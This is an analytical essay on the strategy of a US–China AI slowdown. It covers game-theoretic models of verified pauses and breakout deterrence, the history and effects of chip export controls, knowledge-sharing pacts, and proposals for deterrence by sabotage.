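If the United States and China agreed to stop, each would still need enough time to catch the other cheating and respond. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the most detailed proposal for stopping together, recommends a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In the plan's scenario, they make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Gan wrote *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of the payoffs used earlier, to work out what such a pause would need in order to last.

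The model's numbers illustrate a scenario and are not estimates. Several come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals on which the AI Futures Project spent less than a week. The project judged that America leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if America halted. "For the sake of example", it also put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if development went ahead at full speed. Gan chose most of the other inputs, so how the model's parts affect one another matters more than any date it produces.

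The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate the engineering work behind AI to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but a developer needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. AI also speeds up research on AI, so half of the progress and three-quarters of the danger come in the last three months. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

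### When the leader pauses alone

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower continues its research but has less left to copy as it closes the gap.

Let a be the progress that the follower makes each month by its own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. When the gap is G, it shrinks at the rate

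dG/dt = −(a + δG).

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time,

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower kept up its speed at that moment, it would close the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the ordinary meaning of a lead. Suppose that this lead is six months and u is 3.9, so that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the halt. The follower closes 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months. It slows as there is less left to copy, falling to a fifth of its original speed by the time it draws level, so the last 31 per cent takes another six months and the leader's pause can last twelve months in all.

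The weak point in this calculation is the share that comes from diffusion. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's two judgments, assuming they were consistent, rather than measuring it. In the full model, where research also accelerates, the share is 81 per cent. In the simpler version above, a catch-up time of a year would require a share of 94 per cent if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight. If the follower relied entirely on its own research, a six-month lead would allow a pause of six months at most.

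What the leader does during the pause matters even more than its length. If the leader pauses for a year and moves its research compute to safety, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model is 29 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a full-speed race. If it instead uses all its compute to serve customers that year, the chance is still 71 per cent, and the follower overtakes it.

The leader could also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the model takes only about 0.86 per cent of the leader's compute, compared with the usual 50 per cent. But at that minimum pace the lead shrinks almost to nothing, and the leader would have no time to react if the follower did better than expected.

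Losing the lead may not be a disaster if the rival that catches up has its own reasons to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader moves a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level, both pause, provided they are not too far ahead of what is safe. A government that thinks its rival fears the technology as much as it does can therefore pause for longer than its rival needs to catch up.

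### Safety rules that make the world less safe

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule for American companies is a monthly cap on the risk each may cause, as judged by independent assessors. Gan tested a similar rule. It lowered the chance that the leader's own programme would cause a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65. But if the follower kept racing, the global chance, which includes the follower's programme, rose from 80 per cent to 97. A rule that made companies use older models for AI research lowered the risk from the leader's programme to 68 per cent but raised the global risk to 87.

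This happens because a cap on monthly risk slows the leader most near the end, when its systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. That gives the follower time to catch up in capability, but nothing restrains its programme and it has been learning about safety only half as fast. With two very dangerous programmes running at once, the follower's share of the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47. Fixed limits on how companies use their compute spread the delay more evenly. If the leader devotes 5 per cent of its compute to making models more capable and 25 per cent to safety, the global risk falls to 41 per cent.

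The AI Futures Project had argued that delays are most valuable late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. It allowed that more time at lower levels of capability might be better if rivals could easily steal or copy American models. It also proposed loosening the cap if China sped up, whereas Gan's leader sticks to its cap whatever the follower does. The 97 per cent figure therefore counts much more strongly against a cap that ignores foreign rivals than against caps in general.

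A cap may also be impossible to meet in time, even without a rival. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that the final system, without any protection, would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Removing that excess would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity of safety research, even with all the compute devoted to safety. Development can take at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 months of delay that the lead allows. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, but if it is less than about 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can keep to the cap and meet the deadline.

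All the global figures so far assume that the first country to reach the end of the period removes the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other one. Gan also ran the model with both countries going on to the end:

| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends both dangers | Risk if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
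| Leader uses older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader limits research compute to 5% | 41% | 86% |
| Leader pauses 12 months for safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause 24 months | 7% | 79% |

The cap makes no visible difference in the right-hand column, so the finding that it raises global risk holds only if the leader's arrival ends the danger. The benefits of pausing also depend on this, because a follower that goes on to finish its own programme, with weaker safety research, still has its most dangerous months ahead. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader, a lone pause would leave a risk of 62 per cent instead of 94. If it kept its weaker programme but adopted half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk would be 47 per cent. These results support Sheehan's case for giving safety techniques to a rival.

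The assumption behind the left-hand column also fits badly with a treaty between equals. A leading country that could end its rival's programme as soon as it finished its own would have the power that the rival fears.

### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price worth paying

In a mutual pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. In Gan's model, a one-year mutual pause leaves a risk of 27 per cent, only slightly below the 29 per cent from a lone pause. Pausing together helps because neither side has to restart after a year to keep its position. If the first arrival ends both dangers, a two-year mutual pause leaves a risk of 7 per cent and a three-year pause 2.3 per cent.

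The pause lasts only if neither side expects to gain from a breakout, a secret advance by a country that promised to stop. The other country's response window is the time it has to detect the breakout and respond before the breakout becomes decisive. Arms control negotiators have long judged verification by whether it leaves time for such a response. In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it could detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. After almost 40 years of arms control, a study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that only this standard could keep a verification system workable.

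Gan sets the window equal to the follower's catch-up time, minus any time the leader needs to restart. In the baseline payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race, while a country that breaks out unanswered gets 3.2. If inspectors discover the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race.

Suppose that monitoring would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that it finds nothing within a window of w months is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

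3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, so the least monitoring that deters is

m = ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the monitoring rate in findings a month. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will not accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than that. The highest rate both countries will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Cooperation is possible only if the rate needed to deter cheating is no higher than this.

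With a 12-month window, deterring cheating requires a detection rate of 0.0319 per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme and would have only a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window. That chance is enough to deter a cheat because its payoff would be 0.7 higher than under mutual restraint if it succeeded, but 1.5 lower if it failed.

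Few governments would be comfortable with a treaty under which two cheats out of three succeed. To reduce a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent, monitoring would have to produce 0.192 findings a month, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for. Deterrence also depends on what the potential cheat believes, so if it underestimates the inspectors' ability by half, they have to be twice as good to deter it.

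### Why the window shrinks

During the pause both countries go on installing chips, which they use to serve customers and to study safety. A country that starts to cheat after a year has four times the compute it had at the beginning and can do research twice as fast. The leader's systems have not improved, so the follower reaches them sooner. Gan gives these figures for a planned pause of 36 months:

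| Month in which cheating starts | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window does not halve every year, because in the model extra compute speeds up the follower's own research but not its copying. The two limits on monitoring meet at month 18.9, when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. After that, well-funded inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would prefer racing, which is worth 1.0, to paying for them. Gan calls this the agreement's clock.

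A government that watched only the gap between the two countries' AI systems would see no change during this time. A fixed deadline for detection would also mislead it. Inspectors who can expose any secret programme within a year are just fast enough at the start of the pause. But if a country begins cheating in month 12 and the inspectors expose it ten months later, they have met their deadline even though that country has already been ahead for more than a month.

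The nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar weakness. President Obama said in 2015 that Iran could then obtain a weapon in two to three months, and that the agreement would extend this to at least a year for well over a decade. But he conceded that better centrifuges might bring the time "almost down to zero" by years 13 to 15 (NPR's *Transcript*). He added that by then the United States would know far more about the Iranian programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018, so nobody found out whether that knowledge would have compensated for the shorter time. In Gan's baseline, inspectors do not improve with practice. If they did, an agreement could last longer.

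Compute would grow more slowly during Plan A's pause than in Gan's scenario. A footnote to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives the plan's growth rates, which imply that compute would double every one to three years from 2034 to 2040. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles a little more than three times in 18.9 months. The same growth would take roughly three to nine years at Plan A's rates, so by this rough conversion a five-year pause might or might not last longer than the equivalent of Gan's baseline period.

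But Plan A would begin its pause with far more compute than the world has today. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2040, progress that would once have taken a year could take less than a day. If the window for responding to cheating is only days long when the pause begins, it helps little that the window shrinks slowly afterward.

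Forethought would prefer to stop building chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, this would keep the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, because only growing compute shortens it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for more compute, because it would let developers reach a given level of capability with less efficient but safer methods, and because chips are easier to guard than ideas. It grants that if the deal broke down, the extra compute could leave the world worse off than if there had been no slowdown at all.

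The same post cites a co-author's guess that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The post's author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the participants, or comes close enough to force them to act, at around 20 per cent. If those guesses are roughly right, secret cheating is the smaller danger. Inspectors cannot stop a government from leaving openly, and the compute built up in the meantime makes the race that follows faster.

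### Cheaper inspection, shared safety research and closer rivals

Halving the price of monitoring in Gan's model keeps cooperation going until month 31.8. By then, so little of the 36-month pause remains that a cheat could not catch up before the leader restarts. Doubling the price rules out an agreement from the first day. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader is slow to respond, at month 14.8 if it needs one month to restart its programme and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

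The baseline cost of monitoring looks high. At the start of the pause, each country spends 0.86 on it, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing the technology. In a summary of a podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that verification hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. If that is even roughly right, the cost of equipment will not end an agreement after 19 months. It would then matter more whether inspectors can find a hidden programme at all. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), hiding even a very large AI facility would be difficult, but nobody can rule it out with full confidence.

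An agreement can also make cooperation more valuable, for example by committing the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this commitment cuts the risk from a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the payoff formulas raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

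That result holds only if the benefit ends with the agreement. Gan assumes that after a breakout the follower returns to its own weaker safety programme, but the follower would not forget what it had already learned. If the same cut in risk also applied to advancing alone and to racing, a breakout would be worth 3.5 and a race 1.4. The window needed would then be 12.6 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day, and no agreement could start. This calculation is not Gan's, and it assumes the extreme case in which everything learned carries over. The difficulty with Sheehan's safety in parallel also arises because what is learned carries over.

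The faster a follower can do its own research, the more monitoring is needed to deter it from cheating. In the baseline, the follower relies heavily on copying, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace, which it could achieve with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. That seems low for China. According to Forethought, Plan A assumes that China has a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal. If China used it equally well, its research would run at about 32 per cent of the American pace. The nearest cases in Gan's table are 27 per cent, where cooperation ends at month 8, and 42 per cent, where it ends at month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline, and no agreement could begin at the baseline price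 of monitoring.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately, so how long cooperation can last depends on how large a lead the cheat needs. Cooperation can never start if a lead of six months' progress is decisive, but it can last until month 12.4 if the cheat needs twelve months' progress. The value of a short lead in AI is disputed, and people who think it would be decisive should also expect an agreement to be hardest to keep.

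How long cooperation lasts also depends on the expected result of a race. Gan's baseline assumes that each country would get half of the control if they raced. If the leader would get 55 per cent, the follower has less to gain from mutual restraint and more to gain from cheating, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the follower would get 55 per cent, cooperation lasts until month 25.7. The country in the weaker position is therefore usually the one an agreement has to satisfy.

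Plan A would make the two countries more alike. Forethought objects that it makes algorithms public and lets China nearly catch up in compute. By 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20. On Gan's assumptions, China's research would then run at about three-quarters of the American pace. In the closest case in the table, the window is 6.0 months at the start, which is too short for any agreement under the baseline assumptions. Openness makes inspection easier, which may make an agreement workable despite the short window. But it also removes the technical lead that would have given the United States time to respond.

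### False alarms, secrets and the race that remains possible

In Gan's game every finding is true, public and accepted. Real inspectors would sometimes mistake safety research or a busy commercial data centre for a secret programme. A 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month adds up to about a 30 per cent chance of at least one during a 36-month pause. A leader that restarted at every alarm could end an agreement nobody had broken. If it waited for confirmation, it would use up part of the response window.

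Monitoring takes resources, and it also requires a country to reveal information to inspectors. Katzke and Futerman discuss a paper by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare largely because the openness that shows compliance also exposes military secrets. Arms control works best for technologies that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones and not widely used in the rest of the economy, so Katzke and Futerman think it unlikely to succeed for AI in general. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, because states would probably accept some loss of secrecy to avoid so great a danger.

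Even a moderate loss from openness would shorten the agreement. Suppose each country loses 0.3 in the baseline, a fifth of what it gains from cooperating. It will then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5, the window needed rises to 8.62 months, and cooperation ends after about a year instead of 19 months. If the loss is more than about 0.64, the agreement cannot begin.

Gan also has to assume that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader's frozen systems, but then it has nothing left to copy and its own research is slow. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it passes the follower again and reaches the end of the period first, at month 39.6. If only the final result matters, this breakout fails even without monitoring. The deadline for catching cheating applies when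 a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the cheat can steal secrets, disable networks or make threats before the leader recovers.

The agreement can be shortened by making a race either more or less dangerous. At the simulation's 80 per cent risk from a race, twice the figure in the payoffs, the leader prefers waiting to racing, so its threat to restart is not believable and monitoring deters nobody. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the leader's threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1 at the baseline price and month 5.3 at half that price. The baseline's 18.9 months therefore depend on Gan's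 choice of a middling level of danger.

Even when every condition holds, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that has signed the agreement and paid the inspectors still does better by racing if it expects the other to race. Monitoring can make restraint a reasonable choice for a country that expects its rival to comply, but it does not create that expectation. Gan assumes that a country whose rival advances always does better to advance too, which rules out the more hopeful result that Fudenberg and Koh found when the danger is high. The same assumption makes the threat to restart believable. Without it, a treaty that relies on that threat would not deter cheating unless the danger were so great that neither country wanted to advance even alone.

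## Export controls and threats of sabotage

A state that cannot persuade a holdout to accept restraint can still try to slow it down by refusing to sell it what it needs or by threatening to sabotage what it builds. The United States has restricted exports to China of the chips used to train AI since October 2022. Threatening sabotage remains mostly a proposal.

### Why a few suppliers matter

Very few companies can do the hardest steps in making an AI chip. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory to feed it data quickly, and almost all of that memory comes from two South Korean companies and one American company. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It has never shipped its most advanced type of machine to China, because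 the Dutch government will not license the sale.

Most of these companies are not American, but the US government claims authority over foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology or software, as all makers of advanced chips do. It has also persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment.

### The rules since October 2022

The first rule required licences to export advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them to China. It covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) by judging chips mainly on processing power. Since then exports to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries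 abroad have also needed licences, a requirement that the bureau restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

After that, US policy shifted between tighter and looser controls. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put most of the world under a licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. That November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a separate rule that extended restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies.

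The largest concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse any application to sell China Nvidia's H200 or its equivalents. Officials would instead consider each application on its merits. Sellers had to show that the sales would not delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the shipments. China could receive at most half as many of any chip as American customers did.

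On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in other countries, and the new rule targets this practice. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text, calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, the US government's current name for AI chips in general.

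"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. That is roughly 760 H200s. Linked sites count together towards the limit, so an operator cannot stay under it by spreading the work across them. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

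The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusual risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies operating there are largely exempt. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

### What the controls have done

Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that, despite the controls, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed replacing the Biden rule. At about $30,000 a chip, a billion dollars buys more than 30,000 chips. The department had also faced reports that it ignored smuggling. American investigators have been examining Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, since 2024 as part of an inquiry into the suspected diversion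 of chips to China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year, and Huawei's chips were weaker than Nvidia's. If both figures are about right, smuggling was then a major source of China's computing power. Both figures are old, and Chinese production has probably grown since.

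The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked so high that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that estimates of a six-to-12-month gap no longer held.

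*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's gap as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by this measure. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows daily until a better open model appears.

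Chinese models seem to be further behind at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent leading models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Barry puts open-weight models 6-7 months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), and the best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A government worried about cyberattacks therefore has more of a lead than the general rankings suggest.

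These gaps don't measure how much the controls achieved, because nobody knows where Chinese developers would be with all the chips they wanted. Epoch's series also begins after the first rule, so it has no earlier period for comparison. There is some direct evidence that the shortage hurts, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. The controls may limit how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run more than they limit the quality of its best model. If so, the gap in research capacity could be larger than the gap between released models.

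### Computing power and copying

Chip controls slow a follower's own research, while better security at the leader's laboratories slows diffusion, the follower's other source of progress. Gan compares the two for a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time in months | Risk of global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
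| None | 12.0 | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 24% |
| Speed of own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 18% |

The risk figures are based on the assumption that the leader pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead, does safety research in the meantime, and ends the danger from both programmes when it finishes. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, so that its compute doubles every year instead of every six months, adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, but on Gan's assumptions this would mean taking away about 44 per cent of its compute.

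These figures do not establish that security is the better policy. Gan leaves out what each measure would cost and whether anyone could carry it out, and the baseline follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from copying. In Gan's simpler formula, a 10 per cent cut in either research or copying adds about 0.6 months. For a follower that gets 61 per cent of its progress from copying, which is closer to a China with a tenth of America's compute, the same formula gives 0.6 months for the cut in research and 0.3 for the cut in copying. The case for chip controls is therefore stronger when a follower can discover more for itself.

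Slowing compute growth also helps much more during a mutual pause. Gan's baseline agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, by which time the follower's compute has grown about ninefold. If that compute doubled only once a year, the same growth would take nearly 38 months, longer than the planned 36-month pause. This calculation is not Gan's, and it assumes that the follower accepts continued chip controls after signing or that both countries limit their chips.

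Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the most complete form of diffusion. Anyone with enough hardware can then run, modify or further train the model, and its maker cannot take it back. But stopping American open releases would deprive China of little, because America's strongest models are closed and Raschka found that the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American open model. Chinese developers also have other ways to learn from the leaders, including published research, recruitment, theft and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). In 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

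Open weights matter more for the number of possible holdouts. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If the United States and China stopped tomorrow, every published model would remain available, and a third country could build on those models.

American policy has concentrated on chips. The November rule even removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The government had never enforced that control, and it did not apply to published weights, so removing it changes little in practice. But it leaves American companies largely responsible for protecting their own models.

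### What supplier groups have managed

Governments have used export controls before, on nuclear and biological goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members including China, sets common conditions for selling reactors, enrichment equipment and related goods. The Australia Group formed in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and later extended its controls to dangerous microbes and equipment such as large fermenters. Neither group's rules are legally binding. Members of both groups tell one another which sales they refuse, so that a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier.

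Iraq bought anthrax strains from an American culture collection before the biological controls existed. The Australia Group made such purchases harder, but a state can still collect microbes from nature and use ordinary laboratory equipment. Nuclear programs depended more on specialized goods that suppliers could withhold. Nuclear export controls did not stop Pakistan, but evading them took years, which gave other governments time to notice. Chips, like nuclear goods, are hard to obtain without established suppliers, and chip production depends on even fewer of them.

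Supplier groups mostly restrain countries with small industries, whereas the chip controls target China, which is the world's largest manufacturer and has a strong incentive to build what it can't buy. Suppliers also attached conditions that a buyer could meet. A country that accepted nuclear inspections could buy a reactor, just as a country that joined the Montreal Protocol could go on trading with its members. The chip rules name countries and would still apply to China if it paused frontier AI, so they can delay a holdout but give it no reason to accept restraint.

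### Self-sufficiency, mistrust and borrowed time

Critics say the controls push China to make its own chips. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. But China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, and when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China, Chinese buyers ordered few. Selling chips to China evidently does not end its drive for independence. The chip controls do encourage China to make its own chips, but the controls on chipmaking equipment slow that effort.

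How much this objection matters depends on how long the contest lasts. If the next few years decide it, America may gain from delaying China, even if China has an independent chip industry in 2035. If AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did, America may have given up its largest source of leverage for a temporary advantage.

The controls may also make agreement harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons, and that suspension was due to expire within days. Holding a rival back is also a poor way to build the trust that an assurance game requires. Xi and Trump still promised more cooperation on AI when they met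 in Shenzhen, although Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the chip disputes remained open. Mistrust may also have had less visible effects, such as leading both governments to decide that an offer was not worth making.

A more damaging objection is that the leader may use the extra time to keep racing. In Gan's model, pausing alone does little good unless the leader uses the pause for safety research. No American law reserves any of the time gained from chip controls for safety, and the January rule states that their purpose is to maintain "technological superiority". Supporters can fairly answer that a close race would be even worse.

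### Knowledge in return for restraint

The opposite approach is for the leader to give the laggard something. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model two states that build up knowledge through research whose results depend partly on luck. Some discoveries harm both states if either deploys them. The first state to reach a major milestone they call transformative AI wins a large prize at the other's expense. The leader can share some of its knowledge at any point. Under the pact they study, the laggard gives up the dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

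Paying the laggard not to race would be simpler than sharing knowledge, but it would be hard for either side to trust the other. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and the leader will have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing.

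Whether the pact works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If small, early advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be willing to stay out of the race. If those advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the leader will bargain only with a laggard close enough to threaten it, but a laggard that is nearly level may prefer its chance of winning to a deal. A pact is then possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, so very effective chip controls could remove the leader's reason to offer one.

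The pact does not need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager point out that a leader that hides its discoveries from the laggard probably cannot sell products based on them without being found out. That check is weaker now that AI companies can use an unreleased model to speed up their own research.

Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear help, which they think was important in persuading countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to join. India's use of a Canadian reactor for its bomb showed the risk of such help. The risk is greater with AI because a general model that helps to design medicines may also help to design its own successor. The safest things to share are probably safety techniques and finished services that run on the leader's computers. But the laggard's power to resume the race was supposed to hold the pact together, and a service that the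 leader can switch off doesn't give the laggard that power.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable the projects needed to achieve it. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They thought AI projects were so easy to damage that the great powers were already in this position.

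A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI project. If the project looked dangerous, the state could use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make these steps clear to one another in advance, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

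Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack, sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds, so the threatening state must know when the project is becoming dangerous. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is serving customers or training a system that will automate AI research. A state that strikes early may therefore hit an ordinary business, while waiting for proof may leave it too late to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), stressed this uncertainty and doubted that an attack would set a rival back far enough. A developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and move to other computers.

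Gan's baseline payoffs can be used to estimate how reliable sabotage would have to be. A state gets 3.2 if it advances alone and its rival does not respond, and 2.5 from mutual restraint. Suppose a successful attack returns both countries to restraint, leaving the offender with 1.9 because it has wasted its extra development costs. The threat then deters only if the attack has at least a 54 per cent chance of success. Gan's inspectors needed only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, because a cheat who was caught fell back into a race worth 1.0, which is a harsher punishment than losing the development costs.

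The threat must also be believable. A state that joins its rival's race gets a payoff of 1.0. If an attack were certain to succeed but might start a war as bad as a catastrophe, the state would do better to attack if the chance of war was below about 56 per cent. If the attack worked only half the time and failure led to a race, the limit would be 33 per cent. These calculations, which are not Gan's either, help to explain why the proposal alarms people. A government that believed the stakes were this high would mean its threat, and might accept a high risk of catastrophic war to carry it out.

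Governments have usually been more cautious with strong rivals. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test. They knew about the programme in advance, and the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage, but they decided against it. If China or the United States attacked the other's project today, it would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons over something that many of its own advisers might consider harmless.

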